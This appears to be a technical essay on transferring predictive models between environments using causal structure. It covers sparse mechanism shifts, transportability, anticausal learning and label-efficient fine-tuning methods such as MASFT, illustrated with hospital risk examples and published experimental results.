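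Modularity and autonomy do not imply that few mechanisms change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* states a separate hypothesis, the sparse mechanism shift, that small changes in a distribution "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously" in its causal factorization.

### The argument for saving labels

The case for correcting a model with few labels has five premises:

1. Separate mechanisms generate the data.
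2. These mechanisms can change separately.
3. Only a few of them differ between source and target.
4. We know which ones differ, or can find out.
5. The deployed model has parts that correspond to the mechanisms, so we can replace some and keep the rest.

If all five are true, the target labels only have to determine the parts that changed, and sometimes no labels are needed. Suppose the risk of an outcome stays at 0.1 for young patients and 0.5 for old ones, but the share of old patients rises from 30% in the source to 60% in the target. The average risk rises from 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. A model that uses age needs no correction, and a hospital that wants the new average only has to count its old patients. With the ages of 1,000 target patients and no outcomes, the standard error of the average risk is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points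 if the hospital estimates it directly from 50 labels.

The saving depends on using the causal factorisation. If we instead describe the same data by the frequency of the outcome and the share of old patients among those with and without it, all three numbers change. The outcome's frequency rises from 22% to 34%, and the share of old patients rises from 68% to 88% among those with the outcome and from 19% to 45% among those without it.

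The first three premises are empirical claims about the system and its environments. The fourth depends on expert knowledge and the available data, and the fifth depends on how engineers built the model.

### Can mechanisms change separately?

We can factor any joint distribution mathematically, so the first premise has content only if each factor describes a real mechanism. The causal factorisation relies on the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything that it does not affect, given its direct causes. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that this condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject that idea.

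In rough outline, Hausman and Woodward argue from modularity, which lets us manipulate X without disturbing the mechanisms of other variables. If we hold the direct causes of X fixed, any remaining variation in X acts like a small manipulation. If Y varies with it, X must affect Y. So if X does not affect Y, the two must be independent once we fix the direct causes of X. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations of the causal Markov condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously.

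The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that there can be causality without modularity. She names Pearl, Hausman and Woodward among those who treat modularity as a universal feature of causal systems. In one of her examples, the shape of a carburettor's chamber helps to fix the strength of several causal relations at once, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one relation alters the others too.

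Another counterexample to the Markov condition is a factory whose process yields a chemical on 80% of the days it runs, and a pollutant on exactly the same days. Given that the process ran, the condition implies that the chemical and the pollutant occur together on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of days, but they actually do so on 80%. A defender of the condition can restore it by adding a variable for whether the reaction took place. Cartwright responds that a genuinely random cause may produce both effects in one step, with no intermediate variable to add.

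After Cartwright (2002) published *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledged gaps in their argument and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof is invalid. Cartwright also objected that its premise is not really about manipulation, because it requires only that any relation that passes a certain test be causal. Another critic, in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, found that the argument supports only a substantially weaker conclusion, partly because it assumes independence between pairs of variables. Three variables can be independent in pairs but not together. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent,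 but any two determine the third.

Correcting the model for Hospital B requires that the particular difference between A and B left most of the mechanisms unchanged, not that modularity holds everywhere. This is possible even in a system that Cartwright would call non-modular. The carburettor example still shows a real danger, because one decision can change several mechanisms in the model. A new electronic record system, for instance, might change how staff record symptoms, which tests they order and which patients they follow up.

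### Have only a few changed, and which ones?

Mechanisms can be independent and still change often. If a system has ten mechanisms and each changes independently with probability 0.1, there is a 99% chance that at most three change. If the probability is 0.5, the mechanisms are still independent, but that chance falls to 17%. The number of mechanisms that change also depends on how finely we divide the system. A single change in laboratory procedure affects one mechanism if we model the laboratory as a whole, but several if we model each test.

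Much of the research that uses the sparse shift hypothesis assumes it without testing it. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, uses a prior under which any one mechanism is unlikely to change. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses the hypothesis to infer the causal graph. It counts how many conditional distributions change between pairs of environments under each candidate graph, then selects the graph with the fewest changes. In the age example, one factor, P(age), changes in the order from age to outcome and two change in the reverse order, so the method would choose the first. According to *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025), the factorisation with the fewest changes also gives the shortest description of the data, under the paper's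 assumptions about how the data are encoded.

These methods can be useful when a shift is sparse, but their results are not evidence that it is. A method that searches for the graph with the fewest changes will always find one, even if nearly every mechanism has changed. Shifts that change nearly every mechanism are common enough in practice to need separate treatment, and checking whether a particular shift is sparse requires outside knowledge or fresh data.

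### Does the model have matching parts?

An ordinary predictive model may have no part that corresponds to a single mechanism. Suppose a quantity Y has mean 0 and variance 1, and two instruments each measure it with independent noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y gives each reading a weight of 1/3. If the first instrument deteriorates and its noise variance rises to 4, the best weights become 0.11 and 0.44. Both weights have to change even though only one mechanism did, so an engineer who refitted only the first weight would leave some avoidable error.

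The mismatch is greater with images. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* describes a robot finger that moves and makes a cube fall. Few causal variables change, but many pixels do, and a change in lighting can alter every pixel. For a network that works directly on pixels, a sparse causal shift would therefore appear dense unless some of the network's internal variables match the causal ones.

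Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, showed that a system can learn matching parts in a simple case. They altered each image of a handwritten digit with one of ten transformations, chosen at random: a shift in one of eight directions, inverted contrast or added noise. Ten small networks then competed to restore each image, and only the one with the most convincing result was trained on it. The networks came to specialise in different transformations, and they could also restore characters from other alphabets, which were absent from their training data. The researchers applied the transformations separately, so the first two premises were true by construction. The experiment does not show that mechanisms separate as cleanly in naturally occurring data.

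### When a relation carries over and when it needs reweighting

Selection diagrams show which mechanisms may differ between two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim start with a causal graph that both populations share and add a node S with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. If S points to every variable, the populations may have no mechanisms in common, and the source data cannot help.

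A causal relation is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine its value in the target. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a researcher wants to apply the results of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where only observational data exist. If the two cities differ only in who tends to seek the treatment, the treatment's effect carries over unchanged, because the trial assigned it at random.

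If the cities differ in age and the effect depends on age, the researcher has to reweight the results for each age group z:

Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pₛ(y | do(x), z) · Pₜ(z)

This is the same calculation that took average risk from 0.22 to 0.34. The formula changes if the treatment affects z, as when z is cholesterol level in a trial of a heart drug. If people in New York differ only in how their cholesterol responds to the drug, the weights become Pₜ(z | x), the distribution of cholesterol among New Yorkers at each level of treatment.

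Reweighting by the wrong variable can create an error where there was none. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with language skills that stand in for age. A hospital might use missing e-mail addresses in the same way. Suppose that 30% of hospital A's patients are old, with the same risks of 0.1 and 0.5, and that the hospital has no e-mail address for 20% of young patients and 80% of old ones. That is 38% of all patients. In hospital B, the figure is 59%. There are at least two possible explanations:

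| | Average risk in B | Estimate after reweighting by e-mail status |
|---|---|---|
| B's patients are the same age, but its staff collect fewer addresses from the young | 22% | 26% |
| B's staff collect addresses as A's do, but 65% of its patients are old | 36% | 26% |

The hospital should have left the average alone in the first case and reweighted by age in the second. The e-mail records are consistent with both cases, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the hospitals.

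The same diagrams show whether a prediction still holds after a shift. P(Y | A, R), the risk given age and the analyser's reading, stays the same if the inputs A and R block every path from S to Y. An input blocks a path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it. In that case, using it as an input opens the path. If S points to age, A blocks the path and the prediction still holds. If S points to the reading, as with the new analyser, the path S → R ← M ← Y is open because R is an input, and the prediction changes. An arrow from S to the disease or to the marker also changes the prediction.

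Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph. They also leave aside small samples and uncertainty about the graph. Their theory gives either a formula or a proof that none exists, but no estimate in the second case. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interval instead. The user states which mechanisms differ and how far they may have moved, and the method calculates bounds on the effect that hold for every target within that range. In tests on simulated data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true effect when the permitted range was as large as the actual shift. The bounds are not guaranteed to hold if the user underestimates the shift.

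### Why the causal direction matters

Most hospitals have unlabelled data from many patients, and whether these data can help depends on the direction of causation between the inputs and the outcome. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call prediction causal when the inputs cause the outcome and anticausal when the outcome causes the inputs. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal because the digit a person means to write causes the image. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) points out that in medicine it is often clear which inputs help cause an illness and which are symptoms.

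In causal prediction, unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in the outcome's mechanism. Suppose the risk for hospital B's old patients is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The patients' ages are the same either way, so even a million unlabelled records would not show the difference. However, if 60% of patients are old, a random sample of 50 labelled patients would include about 30 old ones, enough to estimate their risk with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

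In anticausal prediction, a change in how common the outcome is also changes the inputs:

P(X) = Σ_y P(X | Y = y) · P(Y = y)

Hospital B can therefore estimate prevalence from the share of patients that a classifier flags, as in the earlier label shift example. Schölkopf and colleagues show that this requires P(X | Y) to be invertible, meaning that different outcome distributions always produce different input distributions. A test that flags half of the sick and half of the healthy fails this condition. So does a single yes-or-no flag when patients may have any of three diseases, because one flag rate cannot determine two unknown frequencies. Schölkopf and colleagues also suggest ways to tell whether P(Y) or P(X | Y) has changed, but these need further assumptions, such as that noise adds to the effect of Y.

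The same reasoning applies to semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data to improve a model within one environment. If P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), unlabelled inputs should not help in the causal direction. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published benchmarks. In a comparison of regression methods, unlabelled data reduced the error on anticausal problems (p = 0.016) but did not significantly reduce it on causal ones (p = 0.65). This fits the theory, although a nonsignificant result from a small collection of datasets is weak evidence that the benefit is zero. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

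Unlabelled data have one use even in the causal direction. A simple model fitted to finite data is most accurate where the source had the most patients, and unlabelled inputs from the target show where accuracy matters now. Reweighting the source data to match those inputs can therefore improve the fit, even if the mechanism is unchanged.

Many clinical models use both causes and effects of the outcome as inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) treats the causes as in covariate shift and uses unlabelled data only through the effects. The inputs to the heart-failure model from the Dutch study are harder to classify. Age may be a cause of hospitalisation, but NT-proBNP is neither a cause nor an effect of it. NT-proBNP reflects strain on the heart, which later leads to hospitalisation. A hospital would have to include that strain in the model as an unmeasured variable before it could tell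 what can be learned from the unlabelled markers.

### Systems with feedback

The examples so far assume that causation runs in one direction. In heart failure it often runs both ways, because a weak heart impairs the kidneys and failing kidneys put more strain on the heart. In *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026) study how such feedback affects transportability. A digital twin is a simulation of a real system, used to predict the results of an intervention.

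Their simplest case has two quantities that hold each other down:

- q₁ = θ₁ − b₁q₂ + noise
- q₂ = θ₂ − b₂q₁ + noise

If θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1 and b₁ and b₂ are both 0.5, solving the two equations together gives an average of 0.67 for each quantity. If b₁ then falls to 0.3, the average rises to 0.82 for q₁ and falls to 0.59 for q₂. Both averages have changed, although only the first mechanism has. In general, a change to one mechanism in a loop can affect every variable in it. A hospital that looked for changed averages would find them throughout the loop and might wrongly conclude that the shift was dense.

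Ignoring the loop can also give the wrong answer about transport. Dadgostari and Nazemi consider the effect of θ₁ on q₂ when both coefficients equal b. The two equations give an effect of −b/(1 − b²), which is −0.667 in a source where b = 0.5 and −0.330 in a target where b = 0.3. A graph that leaves out the feedback has no path from θ₁ to q₂, so it implies that the effect is zero in both and needs no correction.

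Modularity can still help. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that a hybrid model gives the right distribution if it combines the unchanged mechanisms from the source with the changed ones from the target and solves all the equations together. In the example with b₁ = 0.3, keeping the old equation for q₂ and replacing the one for q₁ gives the correct averages of 0.82 and 0.59. The theorem requires independent noise terms, a rule that selects one equilibrium, and the correct noise and equation for each relevant mechanism.

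The hard part is learning the changed mechanism. In a loop, each variable is both a cause and an effect of the other, so an ordinary regression mixes the two directions. Dadgostari and Nazemi give two linear systems with the same variances and correlation. Raising the second variable by one unit raises the first by 0.2 in one system and 0.4 in the other, but regression gives a slope of 0.5 in both. With Gaussian noise, no number of passively collected labels would distinguish the two systems, so someone would have to intervene or already know part of the system.

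Even experiments cannot always determine what would have happened to a particular individual under a different treatment. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that, under certain conditions, for any finite set of experiments there are two systems that produce the same results but differ in this individual outcome. Experiments can still test claims about the distribution of outcomes after an intervention.

These difficulties matter less for a hospital that only wants a risk score. The right slope for predicting the first variable from the second without intervening is 0.5 in both systems, and the hospital can estimate it from ordinary labels. It would need the causal slope to predict the effect of a treatment, or to replace one mechanism in the loop and keep the rest.

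## How many labels are needed when only part of the system has changed?

For linear models, Ha and Chen prove that the number of target labels required can depend on the dimension of the change instead of the size of the model. In their setting, a numerical outcome Y causes d inputs, which may also affect one another:

- Y = ε_Y
- Xᵢ = bᵢY + Σⱼ BᵢⱼXⱼ + εᵢ

Here bᵢ is the outcome's direct effect on input i, and Bᵢⱼ is the direct effect of input j on input i. Prediction is therefore anticausal, meaning that it infers a cause from its effects, as when a chemist estimates the moisture of corn from the light it absorbs. The available data are many labelled source cases, many unlabelled target cases and n target labels. The goal is the best linear prediction of Y in the target.

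A learner that uses only target data is limited to the d/n rate given earlier. Ha and Chen show that adding unlabelled target data does not improve this rate in the worst case. If n is well below d, the excess risk stays above a fixed fraction of the outcome's variance.

To do better, they split the coefficients into a starting point and a correction:

β = β₀ + Uθ

The starting point β₀ comes from source data, sometimes with unlabelled target data. U lists r directions in which the best target coefficients may differ from β₀, and θ gives the distance to move along each one. If U is known, the target labels are needed only to estimate θ. This is a regression with r unknowns, so its excess risk is about σ²r/n. With 100 inputs, r = 5 and 100 labels, r/n is 0.05. A regression on target labels alone would need about 2,000 labels to reach the same excess risk. For the heart-failure model, which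 has six coefficients, even r = 1 would reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of six.

In practice, the learner has to estimate β₀ and U, and how to do so depends on what has changed. Ha and Chen analyse three kinds of change:

| What changes | Starting point | Where the directions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes add noise to the inputs and the outcome | Source regression on the unaffected combinations of inputs | Unlabelled source and target inputs |
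| The effects of r inputs on other inputs | Ordinary source regression | A search for few changed coefficients, using the target labels |
| The outcome's effects on the inputs | Regression on combinations that behave alike in several sources | Differences between the sources |

### Hidden causes that add noise

Suppose an infection circulating near hospital B raises several blood markers and also worsens the outcome. In the model, r hidden variables appear in the target and add to both the inputs and Y, while every bᵢ and Bᵢⱼ stays the same. Ha and Chen correct the source model in four steps:

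1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the inputs in the source and in the target. Their difference shows the r directions in which the hidden variables have increased the spread of the inputs.
2. Fit a regression to the source data, using only combinations of inputs that these variables do not affect. This gives β₀.
3. Multiply the r directions by the inverse of the target covariance matrix. The result is U, which allows for correlations among the inputs.
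4. Estimate θ from the target labels.

The second step works because the unaffected combinations have the same variances and the same covariances with Y in source and target. The first three steps use no target labels.

With high probability, the excess risk is at most of the order of

r/n + d/Nₛ + d/Mₛ + d/Mₜ

where Nₛ is the number of labelled source cases, and Mₛ and Mₜ are the numbers of unlabelled source and target cases. The constants depend on how strongly the inputs are correlated and on the size of the change. A weak hidden cause barely alters the covariance matrix, so finding its direction takes more unlabelled data. Ha and Chen also prove a lower bound of order r/n. No method can do better over all systems of this kind, however much source and unlabelled data it has.

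The one exception is when the hidden variables affect the inputs but not the outcome. The covariance between inputs and outcome is then the same as in the source, so a learner can combine it with the target covariance matrix of the inputs to obtain the best coefficients without any target labels.

A simpler example in the same paper has three inputs whose averages differ between source and target. The starting method, domain invariant projection, fits the source data while requiring the average prediction to be equal in both environments. Ha and Chen give these coefficients:

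- Estimate without target labels: (47, 59, 71)/272, or about (0.17, 0.22, 0.26)
- Best target coefficients: (1, 1, 1)/4, which is (68, 68, 68)/272

The gap is (21, 9, −3)/272, or 3/272 times (7, 3, −1). Unlabelled data reveal this direction, because it is the difference between the source and target averages multiplied by the inverse of the target's second-moment matrix. They do not reveal how far to move, so the corrected coefficients are

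(47, 59, 71)/272 + θ · (7, 3, −1)

with a single unknown, θ. To estimate it, the learner calculates s = 7x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ for each labelled case, along with the residual e, which is the outcome minus the initial prediction. Least squares gives θ = Σse / Σs². With enough labels, the estimate approaches 3/272. For a case in which all three inputs equal 1, the prediction then rises from 0.65 to 0.75.

The labels matter because the starting point can be very bad if the assumptions are wrong. Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, compared domain invariant projection with an unadapted source model in three small systems:

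| System | Source model | Domain invariant projection | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome causes the inputs, whose averages change | 2.600 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| The inputs cause the outcome | 0.200 | 16.333 | 0.200 |
| The outcome causes the inputs, and its own average also changes | 0.200 | 4.066 | 0.040 |

The figures are average squared errors in the target, calculated with unlimited data. In the second system, the average inputs changed, so the average prediction should have changed too. Forcing it to stay the same made a correct model inaccurate.

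### Changed effects among the inputs

In the second kind of change, r of the inputs affect other inputs differently in the target, but the noise and the outcome's direct effects stay the same. Ha and Chen show that the source and target regressions then differ in at most r coefficients.

In their example with three inputs, X₁ affects X₂ and X₃ differently in the target than in the source. The source coefficients are (−3, −1, 1)/4, and the best target coefficients are (5, −1, 1)/4. Only the coefficient of X₁ has changed, so a learner who knew this could estimate that one coefficient from the target labels and keep the other two.

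When the changed coefficients are unknown, the learner starts from the source regression and minimises the error on the target labels while limiting the total absolute change, Σⱼ|βⱼ − βⱼ,source|. This limit tends to leave most coefficients exactly at their source values. Because the learner must find which coefficients changed, the error from the target labels is r·log d/n instead of r/n, while the lower bound is still of order r/n. The method requires no unlabelled target data.

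The source sample size Nₛ must be at least of the order of d²/r, which for 100 inputs and r = 5 is 2,000 cases before constants and logarithms. The theorem also sets the limit to the exact total difference between the source estimate and the best target coefficients, which nobody knows in practice. In their experiments, Ha and Chen use extra target labels to choose the penalty strength.

### Changed effects of the outcome

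A disease may raise a blood marker more in one population than in another, which changes bᵢ. For this kind of change, Ha and Chen require at least r + 1 labelled source environments. They also assume that the difference between the target's b and a source's b is a combination of differences already seen among the sources. This assumption fails if the outcome's effect on some marker is the same in every source but different in the target.

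Suppose the outcome Y raises each of three inputs, the inputs do not affect one another, and Y and the noise terms all have variance 1. In hospital A, every bᵢ is 1, and the best coefficients are (1, 1, 1)/4. In hospital B, b₁ is 2 and the other two are still 1, and the best coefficients are (2, 1, 1)/7. Changing one mechanism has changed every coefficient, as with the two instruments earlier.

A second source hospital with a different b₁ would show that this effect varies. The starting method, the conditional invariance penalty, allows only combinations of inputs whose average for a given outcome is the same in every source. Here it drops the first input and gives the coefficients (0, 1, 1)/3. In hospital B, their average squared error is 0.33, worse than the 0.19 of hospital A's model. But they differ from the best coefficients only along (3, −2, −2), a direction that can be calculated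 from unlabelled target inputs, so estimating one number from target labels can bring the error close to the minimum of 0.14.

Without unlabelled target inputs, the learner has to use a source covariance matrix and search r + 1 directions instead of r. The excess risk is then at most of the order of r/n + d/Nₛ + d/Mₛ, where Nₛ is the size of the smallest labelled source sample. The matching lower bound of r/n applies only to methods that do not use unlabelled target data, so it does not rule out that such data could further reduce the number of labels needed.

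### Few changed coefficients or few changed mechanisms?

Earlier transfer methods assume directly that few regression coefficients change, without any assumption about mechanisms. *Predicting with Proxies* (Bastani, 2018) develops such a method for cases where a large dataset measures something close to the prediction target. For example, Expedia has far more data on clicks than on hotel purchases. Models of the two had similar coefficients except for price, because customers look at expensive hotels more readily than they book them. A diabetes model moved between healthcare providers showed a similar pattern. Staff at some hospitals recorded obesity as a diagnosis more often than others, even when patients had similar body mass indices.

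Bastani first fits a regression to the source data and then minimises

(1/n) Σ(y − xᵀβ)² + λ Σⱼ|βⱼ − βⱼ,source|

over the n target labels. If the inputs are uncorrelated, this is equivalent to measuring the apparent change in each coefficient, ignoring changes below a threshold and shrinking the rest. With 100 inputs and a standard error of 0.1 for each coefficient, the largest change produced by chance alone is typically about 0.27. The threshold therefore has to be about that high, and smaller real changes go uncorrected. The need to rule out chance changes in so many coefficients is the source of the log d term.

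If s of the d coefficients change, the total absolute error in the coefficients is of the order of sσ/√n, ignoring logarithms and the error from a finite source sample. For ordinary regression on the target labels, it is dσ/√n. The number of labels needed to reach a given error therefore falls from about d² to s² times a logarithmic factor. These counts are squared, unlike Ha and Chen's, because they are based on the total error in the coefficients rather than excess risk. Bastani also proves that two common shortcuts, averaging the source and target coefficients and giving target cases more weight in a joint regression, improve on the better of the two separate models by at most a constant factor. Averaging retains part of the bias in the changed coefficients and adds noise to all the unchanged ones.

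This method needs the source model's coefficients but not the source patients' records, so a hospital could use a published model without access to its training data.

Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, extended the idea to several sources, of which only some may be useful. Their method, Trans-Lasso, fits a model to a group of sources and then uses target labels to estimate a sparse difference. When it is unclear which sources to include, Trans-Lasso builds candidate estimates from different groups and combines them. Li and colleagues prove that the result is not much worse than a sparse regression on the target labels alone, even if the sources are misleading, which guards against serious negative transfer. However, *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning For High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023) points out that Trans-Lasso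 includes or excludes each source as a whole, so it cannot select individual cases.

The link between these methods and mechanisms is weaker than it may seem. In Ha and Chen's model, if the noise terms are independent and σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ, the coefficient of input j is

βⱼ = k · (bⱼ/σⱼ² − Σᵢ Bᵢⱼbᵢ/σᵢ²), where k = 1 / (1/Var(Y) + Σᵢ bᵢ²/σᵢ²)

The sum in brackets covers the effects of input j on other inputs. Each of these effects is part of the affected input's mechanism, so a change in one input's mechanism can alter the coefficients of all the inputs that affect it. For example, the three inputs of hospital A have coefficients (1, 1, 1)/4. If X₁ and X₂ begin to affect X₃, each with strength 1, only the mechanism of X₃ changes, but the coefficients become (0, 0, 1)/4. A change in bᵢ or σᵢ² can alter every coefficient because it also changes k.

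A change in several mechanisms can also alter only one coefficient. In the example where the coefficients went from (−3, −1, 1)/4 to (5, −1, 1)/4, the mechanisms of both X₂ and X₃ changed, but only the coefficient of X₁ did. Ha and Chen describe the changed connections in this setting as pointing towards r inputs, but their formula gives r changed coefficients when the connections start from those inputs.

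The shift set can therefore be large even when r is small. One hidden cause may disturb the mechanisms of all the inputs and the outcome, yet require a correction in only one direction. The theory covers dense shifts as well as sparse ones, provided the change is concentrated in a few directions. A learner who assumes that few coefficients have changed because few mechanisms have changed may be looking for the wrong pattern.

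### When the kind of change is unknown

A hospital will rarely know which of the three theorems applies. Ha and Chen propose Multi Adaptive-Start Fine-Tuning (MASFT), which prepares several corrected models and lets the labels decide:

1. Build several starting models from source and unlabelled target data.
2. Fine-tune each on the same n target labels, using the directions or the limit that suits it.
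3. Test all of them on a separate set of labelled target cases and keep the one with the lowest error.

With M sources, there are 2M + 1 candidates, since the first two methods each produce one candidate per source and the third produces one from all the sources together. The number of validation labels needed to choose among them grows only with log M. Kostin and colleagues study the problem of choosing from a finite list for predictors based on stable inputs.

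The guarantee requires at least one candidate to be based on correct assumptions. It bounds the excess risk by the error of that candidate plus a term of order √(log M / n_val), where n_val is the number of validation labels. This term falls more slowly than r/n, since halving it takes four times as many labels. With nine candidates and 100 validation labels, √(log 9 / 100) is about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for r/n at r = 5 and n = 100. This comparison is rough because the constants differ, but choosing the model may take as many labels as fitting it.

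### Simulations with 100 inputs

Ha and Chen simulated all three kinds of change with d = 100, using 100 target labels for fine-tuning and another 100 for choosing settings and models. Each source had 6,000 or 10,000 labelled cases. The excess risks below are averages over 20 trials at the smallest r tested.

| Method | Hidden causes, r = 5 | Effects among inputs, r = 5 | Effects of the outcome, r = 4 |
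|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 53.6 | 1.82 | 17.3 |
| Starting point suited to the change | 24.9 | 1.82 | 0.84 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Source model fine-tuned with a squared penalty | 1.07 | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| MASFT | 0.43 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Regression on 2,000 to 2,500 target labels | 0.17 | 0.013 | 0.09 |

Ordinary regression on the 100 target labels had excess risks above 1,000 in all three simulations, but it is a weak baseline because there are as many coefficients as labels. The squared penalty, which pulls every coefficient towards its source value without assuming any structure, is a fairer comparison. Compared with the squared penalty, the methods suited to each simulation reduced excess risk by factors of about 4, 6 and 13. When r doubled, the excess risk of these methods roughly doubled in the first two simulations and rose by about 70% in the third.

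The last row shows ordinary regression with the number of labels at which its d/n equals r/100. Fine-tuning's error was within a factor of two of the error in that row for the first and third kinds of change, but almost six times as high for changed effects among inputs. The extra log d is one likely reason. The source sample may also have been too small. The simulation used 10,000 source cases, but the theory requires about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, for the source error to be as small as the error from 100 labels.

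Choosing the wrong method led to high excess risk. The method designed for changes in the outcome's effects had an excess risk of 54.6 under hidden causes, about the same as the unadapted source model. MASFT usually avoided such mistakes, though its excess risk varied widely between trials in the first simulation (standard deviation 0.45).

Most of the mechanisms changed in every simulation. The hidden causes disturbed all 100 inputs and the outcome. In the second simulation, the effects of the five selected inputs on 99 inputs changed, and in the third, the outcome's effects on 70 inputs changed. Fewer labels were needed because the change was low-dimensional, a property the researchers had built into the data.

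### Experiments on real measurements

The real data come from a light tunnel and three crop datasets. The light tunnel is a laboratory device that shines coloured light through polarisers onto sensors. The models predicted the red light's setting from ten other variables, and researchers intervened on the device to imitate each of the three kinds of change. In the crop datasets, the models used near-infrared spectra to predict moisture in corn, protein in wheat and dry matter in mangoes. The environments differed by spectrometer for corn and wheat, and by cultivar or ripeness for mangoes. Ha and Chen reduced each spectrum to 12 to 14 summary variables before fitting the models.

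The table gives average squared errors over ten random splits of the data. The labels include those used for fine-tuning and for validation. The regression in the fourth column used only the fine-tuning labels, so the last column shows an estimate of its error with both sets. The estimate is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)), the earlier formula for Gaussian inputs, where σ² is the error from the paper's regressions on larger target samples.

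| Task | Labels | Source model | Target-only regression | MASFT | Target-only, all labels (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel, hidden causes | 40 + 40 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Light tunnel, effects among inputs | 40 + 40 | 0.115 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| Light tunnel, effects of the outcome | 40 + 40 | 0.281 | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Corn, spectrometer mp6 | 24 + 12 | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
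| Corn, spectrometer mp5 | 24 + 12 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Wheat, spectrometer B2 | 24 + 24 | 0.186 | 0.762 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| Wheat, spectrometer B3 | 24 + 24 | 0.772 | 0.449 | 0.192 | 0.205 |
| Mango, cultivar Caly | 60 + 120 | 1.208 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.57 |
| Mango, cultivar KP | 60 + 120 | 2.011 | 1.551 | 1.398 | 1.28 |
| Mango, unripe to ripe | 60 + 120 | 1.821 | 2.062 | 1.505 | 1.32 |
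| Mango, ripe to unripe | 60 + 120 | 1.908 | 1.188 | 1.091 | 0.95 |

MASFT had a lower error than both the source model and the target-only regression in all 11 tasks, but the comparison favours it because it also used the validation labels. If the target-only regression had used them too, it would probably have done better than MASFT on all four mango tasks and about as well on most of the others. These estimates are rough, but the formula used to make them reproduces the light tunnel's reported errors with 40 labels to within 0.002. MASFT might also improve if its final model were refitted on all the labels.

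These datasets can show little of the theory's main advantage, because with 10 to 14 inputs a few dozen labels are already enough for a usable regression. The simulations had 100 inputs. The gains were clearest when labels were scarcest, as with corn. However, each corn test set contained only 12 samples, and the same 80 samples had been measured on every spectrometer.

Simple methods without target labels were sometimes just as good. Pooling the source spectrometers gave an error of 0.020 for corn on mp5 and 0.141 for wheat on B2, both lower than MASFT's. But in the light-tunnel task with changed effects among inputs, pooling had an error of 43.9, compared with 0.054 for the regression on 40 target labels. Fine-tuning did not always correct a bad starting point either. On the same task, the two versions of the method for changed effects of the outcome still had errors of 5.3 and 29.6. MASFT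 avoided this severe negative transfer by checking its candidates on 40 validation labels.

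## Can a few labels show which stable predictor to use?

MASFT tests several starting models on held-out target labels and keeps the best. Causal knowledge can supply different candidates, namely source models that each use only some of the inputs. If a hospital suspects that an input's relation to the outcome has changed, it can leave that input out, but it then loses whatever information the input still carries. Target labels can help decide which inputs to drop.

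### Inputs that keep their relation to the outcome

A subset S of the inputs is invariant if P(Y | X_S) is the same in source and target. A model that uses only the inputs in an invariant subset is an invariant predictor. The direct causes of the outcome form an invariant subset if the outcome's mechanism has not changed and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this property to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for every subset of inputs whether one regression on that subset fits all the source environments, with the same error distribution in each. It returns the inputs that all the passing subsets share. With high probability, every returned input is a direct cause. But many subsets may pass. If the environments are identical and the data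 are Gaussian, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns no inputs.

A subset of inputs that passes the invariance test in the sources can still fail in the target. If two source hospitals use the same analyser and differ only in their patients' ages, a model that uses the analyser's readings would pass, but it would go wrong in hospital B, whose analyser reads 20% too high. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues therefore make invariance in the target a separate assumption, because source data cannot test it. They prove that, if the assumption holds, the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error over all targets with the same P(Y | X_S). They also suggest a way to add the other inputs back when target labels are available, but give no guarantee for it.

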